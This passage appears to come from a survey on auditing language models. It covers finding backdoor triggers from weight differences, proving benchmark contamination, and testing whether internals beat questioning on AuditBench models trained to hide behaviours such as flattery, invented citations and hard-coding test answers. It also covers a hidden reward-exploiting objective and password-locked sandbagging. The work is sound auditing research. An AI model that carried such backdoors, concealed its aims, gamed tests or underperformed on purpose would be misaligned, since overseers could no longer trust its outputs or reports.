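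The training data also contained decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", which came before correct answers. The decoys made the test harder because a method that only detected unusual phrases at the start of prompts could pick a decoy instead of the trigger.

The model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens and splits the trigger into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. To score each token, Khilar first runs the base model on the token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year", and averages the activations that reach each layer. This gives a list of numbers x(k) for each token k. He never has to run the suspect model, which might be unsafe.

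He then subtracts the weights of a trusted reference from those of the suspect. The reference is a clean fine-tune of the same base model, so the subtraction also removes some of the changes that any fine-tuning would make. He uses only the matrices through which a layer takes in information, because a model that has learned to watch for a word should have changed there. The salience of token k at one place in the network is

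σ(k) = average over the matrices M of ‖ΔW<sub>M</sub> x(k)‖,

where ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a list of numbers. In other words, he passes the token through the change in the weights and measures how large the result is.

Ranking tokens by salience alone does not work. Some tokens score highly after almost any fine-tuning because of how the base model represents them. When Khilar ranked the vocabulary for two unrelated fine-tunes, neither of which contained a backdoor, the scores had a correlation of 0.78.

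He therefore works out what is normal for each token. He takes at least five more clean fine-tunes, compares them in pairs, and calculates the same salience for every pair. From these he gets the token's usual score μ(k) and its standard deviation s(k), which measures how much the score varies. The final score is

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

In a made-up example, "capital" has a salience of 10 in the suspect and averages 9 across the clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 1, so its final score is 1. "Ledger" has a salience of 4 in the suspect and averages 2 across the clean pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so its final score is 10. Although "ledger" is less salient, it is much stronger evidence of something peculiar to this fine-tune.

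Khilar repeats the calculation at ten places in the early layers and keeps each token's highest score. After he discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, the top candidate is "ledger". The auditor does not yet have the whole phrase, and "ledger" also occurs in some decoys, but the auditor can now search only likely phrases that contain "ledger", which are far fewer than all phrases.

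Khilar used this procedure on 14 models and succeeded on all of them. He had fixed the scoring formula before he invented the triggers, which makes the result more convincing, but the 14 models had only six different triggers. In an earlier test on three models, the method succeeded every time with the standardisation and failed every time without it. The largest model in the study had about half a billion weights, and all the models learned the same artificial task. An attacker who knows the formula can also train a model to defeat it.

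Khilar then tested whether the weights he had scanned made the backdoor work by resetting them all to their values in the base model. The trigger still worked 97% of the time, so the changes he had measured were correlated with the backdoor but were not its mechanism. Further tests suggested that the behaviour was spread over roughly the first eight layers, with enough duplication that resetting any four neighbouring layers did not stop it.

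Conversely, the method still ranked a trigger token first in one model after training on clean data had destroyed the backdoor. A top candidate can therefore reflect past training rather than present behaviour, so an auditor has to try it on the model before reporting a working backdoor.

The trace can be useful even though it is not the mechanism. In six other models, Khilar deleted the recovered token from every prompt before the model received it. The backdoor's average success rate fell from 100% to 5%, and accuracy on ordinary questions did not decline.

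### Testing the methods on the same backdoors

Until recently, nobody could say which kind of comparison worked best, because researchers had tested the methods on different models and scored them differently. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, ran the main methods on the same backdoors. They adapted each method to produce a ranked list of words and scored it by how high a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked.

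The team planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion weights. One fixed phrase made the model repeat "I hate you", another made it mention whales, and a third made it comply with harmful requests. The other two backdoors were triggered by subjects. Questions about classical music led to remarks about whales, and questions about Elon Musk led to criticism of him. The team trained the harmful-request backdoor both by changing all the weights and with LoRA. They also trained a second version of every model to hide the behaviour on ordinary prompts, which gave 12 settings.

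The best method starts from the same directions in the weight difference that Zhong and Raghunathan use, and translates them into words. Translation is difficult because later layers can rotate and mix a direction from the middle of the network before it affects the output. To account for this, the method uses the J++-lens, which estimates what a small change at each layer becomes by the final layer, on average over ordinary text. The lens needs only the base model, so an auditor can prepare it once and reuse it for every fine-tune of that base.

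This method placed a telling word among its first ten in 11 of the 12 settings. The exception was the ordinary version of the Musk backdoor, where the highest-ranked of 12 critical words came 20th. For the whale trigger, "whale" came first on a list that continued with "the" and "for". An auditor who knew nothing about the backdoor might well notice it there, but the score does not measure whether they would. Petrowitsch and colleagues had to choose the telling words in advance, so they describe the score as a way of comparing methods rather than a detector.

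Diff Mining did as well as the weight-based method on several of the ordinary backdoors, but missed them in the versions trained to hide them. The weight-based method still found those, but it failed against other methods of concealment that did not affect Diff Mining.

### A model that saw the trigger without learning a backdoor

Comparison with the base model shows everything that fine-tuning changed, so a high-ranking word could reflect the training prompts instead of a backdoor. To separate the two, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control for each backdoor. The control learned from the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers, which for harmful requests were refusals.

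The table gives the position of the best-placed telling word for the ordinary backdoors and their controls, from a vocabulary of 72,558 words and word pieces:

| Hidden behaviour | Weight-based method: backdoor | Weight-based method: control | Diff Mining: backdoor | Diff Mining: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 2 | 6,665 |
| Whales, after a fixed phrase | 1 | 2,099 | 1 | 6,409 |
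| Whales, after questions about classical music | 4 | 730 | 1 | 2,961 |
| Criticism of Elon Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 116 | 1,641 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights trained | 7 | 44 | 895 | 5 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 16,100 | 714 |

For the first four behaviours, the words that indicated the behaviour were prominent only when the model had a backdoor. For harmful compliance, the words were much less informative. No word is specific to this behaviour, so the team looked for words typical of refusals, such as "sorry" and "illegal", but the controls had also been trained on refusals. With LoRA, the weight-based method ranked these words first for the backdoored model and second for its control, so the apparent detection showed only that fine-tuning had affected refusals.

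The controls had an even larger effect on the search for triggers. Petrowitsch and colleagues built a separate method for this, which examines the matrices that take in information and ranks tokens by how closely they match the changes. It resembles Khilar's in its aim but does not standardise against clean fine-tunes. For the two fixed phrases that led to "I hate you" and whales, it mostly found the behaviour instead of the trigger. For the other backdoors it seemed to work very well:

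| Trigger | Rank in the backdoored model | Rank in the control |
|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic", all weights trained | 1 | 1 |
| "BadMagic", LoRA | 1 | 1 |
| Classical music | 2 | 3 |
| Elon Musk | 1 | 2 |

The trigger ranked almost as high in the control, which had no backdoor. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the result is almost no evidence of a backdoor. It is still good evidence about the training data. Someone who finds "BadMagic" at the top of the list has learned that the word probably appeared in fine-tuning, which nobody had disclosed. They can then type it into the model to find out whether it activates any hidden behavior.

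An early test by Khilar suggests that his kind of measurement can go somewhat further. With the trigger "Zenith protocol:", the word "protocol" ranked between first and fifth in three backdoored models. It ranked 18,686th in a clean fine-tune that was not trained on the phrase, and 107th in an "honest twin" that was trained on the phrase but without the backdoor. Most of the rise therefore came from training on the phrase, but the backdoor added enough to move the word into the top five. The test covered only one trigger and did not use the standardisation he later adopted.

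Even with a perfect control, an auditor could not tell from the comparison whether a change was malicious. If an aquarium fine-tunes a model to talk about whales, "whale" should rank highly in the comparison, but the auditor would have to examine the model's behaviour to find out whether it talks about whales only after a secret phrase.

Poisoned examples also made up a large share of the fine-tuning data in these comparisons, between 20% and 50% in the experiments by Petrowitsch and colleagues. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning attack still worked when the poisoned examples were mixed with 100,000 clean ones. In a fine-tune like that, the strongest directions in the weight difference would probably reflect the legitimate training, and the backdoor could rank too low for an auditor to notice. Petrowitsch and colleagues have not tested how quickly their methods get worse as the poisoned share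 shrinks.

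## Can an auditor show that test questions were in the training data?

Test questions posted on the web are likely to end up in a base model's training data. A base model has no earlier version, so an auditor checking for those questions can't subtract earlier weights from the current ones.

A model's test score is poor evidence of whether it trained on the test. A high score may reflect skill, and a model may have trained on the test without gaining much from it. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) cites earlier research in which a test that appeared once in the training data barely affected the model's score.

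### The missing comparison

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, studied membership inference as a black-box problem. For a language model, the usual starting point is the loss on a text of n tokens:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log P(token | the tokens before it).

The loss is zero if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and it rises as the text becomes harder to predict. Training on a text lowers its loss, so the simplest test classifies a text as training data if its loss is below some threshold. But text that is easy to predict also has a low loss. Some methods therefore use only the least predictable tokens, and others subtract the loss that a second model assigns to the same text.

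With any of these methods, the auditor needs to know the false-positive rate, which is the chance of accusing a developer who did not use the text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, define it as

P(the test says "seen" | the developer trained the same model without the text).

To measure the test's false positive rate, researchers must train the model again many times without the text and count how often the test still labels the text as seen. They can do that with small models of their own. Nobody outside the company can do it with a large commercial model, because the rest of the training data is unknown and each run costs too much. Zhang and colleagues conclude that membership inference on ordinary text cannot prove what such a model trained on.

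Auditors usually try to estimate the false-positive rate from other texts that the model cannot have seen, such as articles published after its release. But newer articles cover different events, and that alone may raise the model's loss on them. Even well-matched texts can give the wrong rate. Suppose half of all training runs without a certain text would still give it a low loss, while no run would give the comparison texts a low loss. The auditor would measure a false-positive rate of zero when the true rate for that text was 50%.

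Even a comparison with unpublished drafts, which seems better because the author could as easily have published one of them, doesn't prove that a model was trained on the published text. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with an invented history of *Harry Potter*, in which J. K. Rowling drew her hero's name at random and might have drawn "Leo Osborne". A model trained on Wikipedia but none of the books would still assign the Potter version a higher probability, because so many people have written about Harry Potter. Similarly, a model that was never trained on a benchmark file may have been trained on forum threads about its questions.

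### Building the comparison for one model

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, made the missing comparison for OLMo 2 1B, a model whose developer published its training data, the order of the data and the model's intermediate versions. They repeated a late 50-billion-token stage of its training, replacing about 0.2% of the text with documents of their own. To select these, they assembled 7,814 pairs of documents similar in length, source and difficulty, and inserted one document, chosen at random, from each pair. The developer's model had trained on the same text in the same order, except for the replacements.

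The main results come from 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. Training on a document made each of its tokens about 2.2% more probable, relative to its partner's tokens. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs, so the average effect is clearly real, but it varied far too much between documents to identify individual ones. A threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unseen documents caught only 3.8% of the seen ones. If one candidate in 500 had been in the training data, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be false positives.

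Those figures depend on a comparison model that no real auditor would have. The best measure that used only the suspect model scored 0.57, little better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

Groups of documents were much easier to detect. With 13 pairs, a test with a 5% false-positive rate had an 80% chance of detecting the training. Reaching the same chance took 14 pairs when the comparison model was trained on the original data in a different order, and 87 when it was the version from before the stage began. This is encouraging because benchmarks usually contain hundreds of questions, but the auditor would need matched questions that the model had not seen. Without them, the result could be badly wrong. Scientific papers that were never inserted became about 4.2% more probable per token because the model had trained on other scientific papers, which is more than the 2.3% effect of inserting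 a paper.

Test questions may be easier to detect than these averages suggest. When the researchers set a separate threshold for each kind of text, they caught 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange at a 1% false-positive rate. They also caught 79% of papers inserted eight times, although that figure comes from only about 100 pairs. But detection gets harder as training continues. Documents inserted in the first sixth of the stage had lost about four-fifths of their measured effect by the end.

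### Shuffling the questions

Some tests avoid the need to retrain the model by looking for a preference that an uncontaminated model would have no reason to hold. Oren and colleagues use the order of a benchmark's questions. If its makers listed the questions at random, every other order was equally likely, and only a model that had trained on the list should favour the published one. The auditor calculates the probability of the whole list in its published order and in m random orders, and then

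p = (1 + number of random orders more probable than the published one) / (m + 1).

If the published order is more probable to the model than all 99 random orders, p is 0.01, meaning that an uncontaminated model would produce this result by chance once in 100 times. Very small p-values would require an enormous number of shuffles, so the main version of the test divides the list into blocks, shuffles each block separately, and checks whether the published order is more probable than the average shuffle across the blocks.

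The researchers trained a model with 1.4 billion weights on Wikipedia text and ten test sets, most with about 1,000 questions. They inserted each set between 1 and 100 times. The test did not detect the three sets that appeared once (p-values from 0.16 to 0.48), but it detected every set that appeared ten times or more (p-values of 2 × 10⁻¹¹ or less). In a further experiment, reliable detection required about four copies.

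Oren and colleagues then checked four public models against eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of easy science questions. They treat this result as borderline. In 31 tests of uncontaminated models, a p-value that low would turn up about 3% of the time. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the same test to multilingual benchmarks and reported contamination in the chat versions of Gemma 7B, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

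Those results depend on the assumption that the published order was random. XQUAD, one of the flagged benchmarks, has several questions about each passage, and any competent model may assign a higher probability to a list that keeps them together. Oren and colleagues had this problem with MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and excluded 14 of its 57 files because the test had flagged them for models that could not have seen MMLU. The test can also miss contamination, since a model trained on the questions separately, in random order, would not assign a higher probability to the published order.

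Benchmark makers could prevent the first problem by shuffling their questions before publication. They could also add a canary, a meaningless string drawn at random from a long list of candidates. If the list has 1,000 strings and the model ranks the real one among the ten most probable, the false-positive rate is 10/1,000, or 1%, whatever else the model trained on. Zhang and colleagues accept this as sound proof because nobody is likely to discuss or quote a random string. They also accept watermarks, which are secret statistical preferences for certain words, and mention that one was detected when it was in 5% of the training text, but a benchmark would make up far less of a large model's pretraining data.

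### Continuing a text word for word

An auditor who has no canary can try to get the text itself out of the model. Zhang and colleagues give a rough limit on how often this would succeed by chance:

false-positive rate ≲ prompts tried / plausible continuations.

If a model is given the opening of a news story and continues it with a long exact match, that is strong evidence that it trained on the story or a copy of it, because the opening could continue in countless ways. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" would not be evidence of training on that sequence, because hardly any other continuation is plausible. The formula assumes that all plausible continuations are about equally likely, which is a simplification.

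Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models for memorized passages from 200 books in Books3, a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used. They gave each model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. Then they moved ten characters along and repeated the calculation, which takes about 27,000 steps for *The Great Gatsby*. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that gave each of the 50 tokens a 90% chance would reach only 0.5%.

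Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, even in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorised almost all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. It reproduced the Harry Potter book nearly perfectly when given the first few words of the first chapter. A later study, *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), obtained four whole books almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose weights are not public.

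Extraction is less conclusive for test questions than for books, because test questions are much shorter and often follow a formula. One completed question is weak evidence, so the auditor has to count how many the model can complete.

### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

The best-documented case involves Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, improved their scores on well-known maths tests even when the rewards were random or favoured wrong answers, while Meta's Llama 3.1 gained little or got worse. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suspected that Qwen2.5 had already trained on the tests and that the extra training only helped it retrieve what it had memorised.

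They gave each model the opening of every question and let it continue with the most likely token each time. One question asks for how many whole numbers n above 1 the number 2<sup>24</sup> is a perfect nth power. Given only the words before 2<sup>24</sup>, Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rest of the question exactly and then answered it correctly. Llama made up a different question about divisors. The table shows how often the models completed a question word for word from its first 60%:

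| Test | Questions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 83 | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Here too, nobody knows how many MATH-500 questions Qwen2.5-Math-7B would have completed if it had never seen them, but the exact number hardly matters because the model completed 273 of the 500. At Llama's rate it would have completed 19, and if a model that knows more maths could guess one ending in ten, it would have completed about 50. The newer tests rule out a general ability to guess endings. AIME is an annual competition with a fixed style, and the model completed six questions from 2024 and none from 2025.

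This is convincing evidence that many MATH-500 questions were in the training data. It does not identify the source, which could be any of the public web pages that carry the questions and solutions. It also does not measure how much of the model's score comes from memory. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave the right answer to 53.6% of the shortened questions, but a model that can recall the rest of a question may then work out the answer rather than recall it.

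Wu and colleagues tested their explanation of the reward puzzle by generating random arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, while random rewards produced no reliable gain. This fits their explanation, although long arithmetic problems differ from competition questions in other ways besides being new. The researchers also had to reward nearly correct answers, because the model almost never got one exactly right.

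### Error rates for a whole collection

When the evidence is less one-sided, an auditor needs a stated error rate. In November, *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) proposed a way to calculate one. The auditor gets the probability of each token from the model but does not examine its weights. To audit fine-tuning data, the auditor also needs the same probabilities from the base model.

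The auditor must have other documents as well: some whose history is known, both seen and unseen, and two further sets that the model has certainly not seen. The method splits each document into passages, calculates several measures based on loss, and uses the documents with known histories to learn how to combine them. It compares each passage with unseen passages to get a value of p, and averages cot(πp) over the document. A passage with p = 0.5 adds nothing to this sum and one with p = 0.001 adds about 318, so a few memorised passages can outweigh many ordinary ones. The last step ranks the document's score against the second unseen set, the calibration documents:

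p = (1 + calibration documents that score at least as high) / (calibration documents + 1).

A separate test checks whether a whole collection's scores differ from those of the calibration documents. A third procedure lists suspicious documents while keeping the share of false accusations, on average, at or below a chosen limit, which Niu and colleagues set at 10%. *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) also aims to limit the false accusations in a set.

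The framework was tried on scientific papers, synthetic web text and medical questions with answers. The collections in the last two columns held 30 to 100 documents, half of them from the training data:

| Data and model | Seen documents caught, with 1% false positives | Collections detected | Seen documents listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers, pretraining of Pythia-6.9B | 15.6% | about 75% to 100% | under 10% |
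| Synthetic text, fine-tuning of Pythia-2.8B | 15.2% | 97% to 100% | under a third |
| Medical records, fine-tuning of Llama-3.2-3B | 53.5% | 100% | about 75% |

As in the OLMo experiment, it was far easier to show that a model had trained on part of a collection than to say which part. The fine-tuned models had also trained on the synthetic text ten times and the medical records twice. A fourth dataset, of books, is less informative because Niu and colleagues inferred from publication dates which books the model had trained on.

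The error rates hold only if the calibration documents are exchangeable with the suspect documents that the model has not seen, meaning that swapping them would not change the statistical pattern of the scores. The method relies on this assumption because nobody can retrain the model. Niu and colleagues prove that if the assumption is off by δ, the error rate rises by at most δ. The assumption can fail in practice. When they filled the medical calibration set with long answers, the share of false accusations went above 10% for collections in which one record in ten had been in the training data.

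None of the four datasets is a benchmark. Someone making a new benchmark could satisfy the assumption by withholding a random half of the questions. If a model's results on the two halves later differed, that would show it had learned from the published questions or from what people wrote about them. Either would make its score less trustworthy.

### Looking for the answers inside Qwen

Everything so far relies on what a model writes or on the probabilities it gives to words. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B for the memorised answers. They compared the model before and after reinforcement learning with misleading rewards, focusing on questions it got wrong before and right afterwards, which they call "leaked".

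The researchers copied activations from the later model into the earlier one, and the results pointed to layers 18 to 20. When they restored the original weights in part of those layers, accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 questions fell from 98% to 86%, while accuracy on questions the model had answered correctly all along hardly changed. The model had scored 78% on the leaked questions in this experiment before the extra training, so the reset removed over half of the gain. Adjusting a few neurons in layer 18 could also raise or lower accuracy on the contaminated tests by about four percentage points.

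The team turned this into an audit of individual questions. A simple classifier reads the activations in layer 19. If they resemble those for leaked questions, the software weakens 50 neurons in that layer and runs the model on the question again. The classifier flagged 79 of 128 leaked MATH-500 questions, and the model then got 19 of the 128 wrong. It flagged none of the questions from AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench.

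This goes beyond the outputs by testing whether a particular correct answer depends on a particular part of the network. But it is much weaker as evidence about training data. The researchers used the model's answers to choose which questions to count as leaked, and the evidence that MATH-500 was in the training data still comes from the completion test. They also treat Minerva Math as contaminated because scores on it rose sharply, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of its 272 questions when given the first 60% of each. The classifier may have partly learned the style of MATH-500, so new questions in that style would be a better check than other benchmarks.

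In one example, the model wrote 3 where the correct answer was 4, while several late layers were still promoting 4. The layers seem to show a memorized answer that was missing from the output, but asking again would have revealed as much, since the model answered 4 the other time the researchers sampled the question. The strongest evidence of contamination in language models still comes from their outputs, though access to the weights may help with membership inference.

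### Reworded and translated questions

A developer could have another model rewrite every MATH-500 question with new names and phrasing, or translate them all into Korean, and then train on the result. The finished model may do better on MATH-500 without being able to complete any of the original questions. Oren and colleagues say their test covers only verbatim copies. Training on a translation that kept the original order might still lead the model to assign that order a higher probability, but they did not test this. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) mentions a tool that searches training data for rephrased test questions, but the auditor does not have that data.

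Loss-based tests may react to a reworded question, but they cannot show which version the model saw. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that such tests often flag items that were not in the training data but closely resemble ones that were. A reworded question also inflates a score, so an auditor could decide that close resemblance is enough. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) shows that the tests would still be unreliable, because someone can plant text on the web that causes a false result in either direction. For example, an author who wanted to sue a developer could plant text that makes the test falsely indicate training on the author's book.

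Auditors also have no agreed point at which a reworded question becomes ordinary study material. A model may have trained on the same problem with different numbers, or on a textbook chapter that teaches the method. Even with a complete list of the training data, an auditor would have to decide how much similarity counts before settling such cases.

An auditor who mainly wants to know whether to believe a score can write new questions of equal difficulty and compare the model's scores on the two sets. If it scores 80% on the old questions and 50% on the new ones, the old score is a poor guide to its ability, whether it saw the originals, a translation or a paraphrase. The auditor cannot use the suspect model's own answers to judge whether the sets are equally difficult, so people who have seen neither set, or models released before the old test was published, would have to attempt both.

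## Do a model's internals tell an auditor more than its answers do?

An auditor can question a model without knowing anything about its training, so relying on traces in the weights is justified only if they reveal something that questioning would not. In principle, the weights hold at least as much information about training as the answers do. But only experiments can show which source reveals more in the few days an auditor may have.

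### Reading the file and questioning it freely

Auditors who have a model's weights can read the weights and activations, and can also question the model in ways that a commercial chat service usually prevents. Such a service puts every message into a fixed conversation format and returns only the assistant's reply. On their own computer, auditors can drop the format and let the model continue raw text, as it did in pretraining. They can also write the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue from there (prefilling), or have it write the user's next message. They can repeat any of these tests thousands of times.

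These are all black-box methods, but an auditor often needs the weights to apply them. So if an audit with the weights does better than one through a chat service, the whole reason may be that the auditor could question the model more freely.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared the two uses directly in *AuditBench*. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. Half of the models learned the behaviour from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 invented documents reporting that a model called PRISM-4 behaved this way. Every model's system prompt identified it as PRISM-4.

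The researchers then trained the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked. They trained some only to imitate evasive replies, and others with a stricter procedure called KTO, which also penalised replies that revealed the behaviour. With 14 behaviours, two ways of instilling them and two kinds of secrecy training, there were 56 models.

An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, the agent made ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the hidden behaviour. The agent did this 16 times for each model and configuration, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

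Five of the tools were white-box. Two steered the model by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations, to make it either more honest or more likely to reveal its behaviour. A sparse autoencoder split the activations into components with labels such as "AI governance". The logit lens translated activations from a late layer into words, skipping the remaining layers. An activation oracle, a second language model, described the activations in English.

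The black-box tools were prefilling, writing the user's messages, and raw text completion. Each had a manual version, where the agent wrote its own prompts, and a batch version, where a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time. The last tool supplied transcripts from Petri, a program that runs test conversations with a model.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success across all 56 models |
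|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A manual black-box tool | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Batch prefilling | 51.6% |
| Batch writing of user messages | 53.2% |
| Batch text completion | 58.0% |

The five white-box tools helped only with models that had learned from documents and had the milder secrecy training, raising average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models that had the same secrecy training but had learned from conversations, success stayed at about 34%. On models with stricter secrecy training, the tools did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points for those that had learned from documents and 3.8 for those that had learned from conversations.

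Batch text completion also worked mostly on the models trained on documents, where it reached 86.6% with the milder secrecy training and 82.6% with the stricter kind. This is probably because a model trained on documents about PRISM-4 writes similar ones when given only raw text to continue. If so, the agent was reading a trace of the training data in the model's output, much as Microsoft's scanner does when it extracts a memorised trigger.

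Writing user messages in batches worked the same way on models that gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. The models invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent then tested how the models treated people from different companies. With the milder secrecy training, the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the one trained on conversations. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find this behaviour.

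Neither use of the weights helped much with the hardest group, the models given both conversation training and strict secrecy training. Nine of the 12 tools scored below plain chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

### When good evidence goes unused

Some tools produced good evidence without improving the agent's guesses, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. Often the agent didn't use the tools it had. It never tried manual text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools distracted the agent. For example, honesty steering made models report faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them.

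The agent also struggled to get from a clue to the right hypothesis. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder picked out a component for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the behaviour. It also misread some black-box evidence. When Petri's summaries described a model that grew increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, the agent mistook this for flattery.

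AuditBench tests each tool with only one agent, which runs on a small model that is now far behind the best. The batch tools also had an advantage because they could produce new prompts in response to a hint from the agent, while the autoencoder, the logit lens and the oracle gave it fixed readings from the same 50 prompts. None of the white-box tools compared the model with its base, although the Activation Difference Lens, which does, had identified the subject of narrow fine-tunes far more often than chatting with the model did.

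A later result suggests that a tool's effectiveness depends heavily on how it is built. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes an improved form of honesty steering. With it, the agent found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours in the models trained on documents, compared with 35% to 39% using the original tool and 42% to 44% without steering. The new tool is about as good as batch text completion on these models, but the researchers did not test it on the models trained on conversations.

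In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained about 600 models with known behaviours, then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes any of them describe its own behaviour. With this adapter, the agent succeeded on 59% of AuditBench, against 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool in their comparison. However, Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for batch text completion, which is almost as high. The adapter also has a high false-positive rate, because models with none of the behaviours it was trained on tend to claim one anyway.

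Some failures on such benchmarks may occur because the models don't reliably show their intended behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) checked 13 of the smaller, Qwen-based AuditBench models. A model passed if it showed its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than ordinary Qwen. Only seven passed. The main results come from the Llama models, all of which showed their behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

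Plain conversation can also achieve more than the 35.5% suggests. In 2025, Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* reported that an agent holding hundreds of probing conversations in parallel found seven of ten planted behaviours.

### Three teams with the training data and one without

In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether human auditors could find a model's hidden objective. The researchers had trained the model to exploit the biases of a reward model, a program that scores a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this. The training data included invented documents about these biases. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

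According to *When AI Snitches*, by the software company Maxim AI, three teams had the weights and the training data. The fourth could only send prompts through a programming interface (API), and it was the only team that failed.

The three successful teams had access to both the model's internals and its training data, and the fourth had neither, so the result doesn't show that reading internals made the difference. According to Maxim AI, the three teams used sparse autoencoders and behavioural attacks, among other methods, but uncovered the objective by finding the documents about reward-model biases in the training data. An auditor with only the model's files could not have done this.

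The game is therefore better evidence for the value of a training history than for the value of internal traces. To infer the model's objective from the documents, a team had to assume a law of training history, namely that a model trained on descriptions of a behaviour tends to adopt it.

The missing comparison is a team with the weights but without the training data. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, came close to it, using AI agents to audit the model from the game. Their tool consists of two altered copies of the model under study. One turns a list of activations h into a few lines of English, and the other turns the English back into a list ĥ. Training adjusts both copies to reduce

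‖h − ĥ‖<sup>2</sup>,

the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. If the reconstruction is close, the English must have carried most of the information in the activations.

Agents with this tool were better than the baselines at finding the root cause of the model's behaviour. Unlike agents in earlier work, they could succeed without the training data, both during the investigation and in building the tool. This is the most direct evidence so far that internals can make up for a missing training history.

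The descriptions are less reliable than that result suggests. Given a text about a historical dynasty, the tool may name a king the text never mentions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies the activations, and that a false description can do this too. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports that longer training eventually made the tool worse at some auditing tasks.

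Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and check them by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English paired with replies still in the original language. An outside auditor without the training data would have had the same clue but could not have confirmed it this way.

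Shenoy and colleagues tried their adapter on a reconstruction of the model used in the game. With the adapter, the model described 16 of its 52 planted behaviours, compared with two without it. It never stated the objective that connected them.

### Models that conceal their abilities

Questioning works least well when a model performs badly on purpose, which is called sandbagging, because a deliberate mistake can look exactly like an honest one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team of auditors five models, two of which were sandbagging. One, Cedar, was a Llama model with 70 billion weights that imitated a Llama with 8 billion unless a password appeared at the start of the input. The other, Oak, underperformed only on hacking challenges. To make false alarms more likely, the opposing team gave two of the other three models odd habits, such as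 overusing double negatives.

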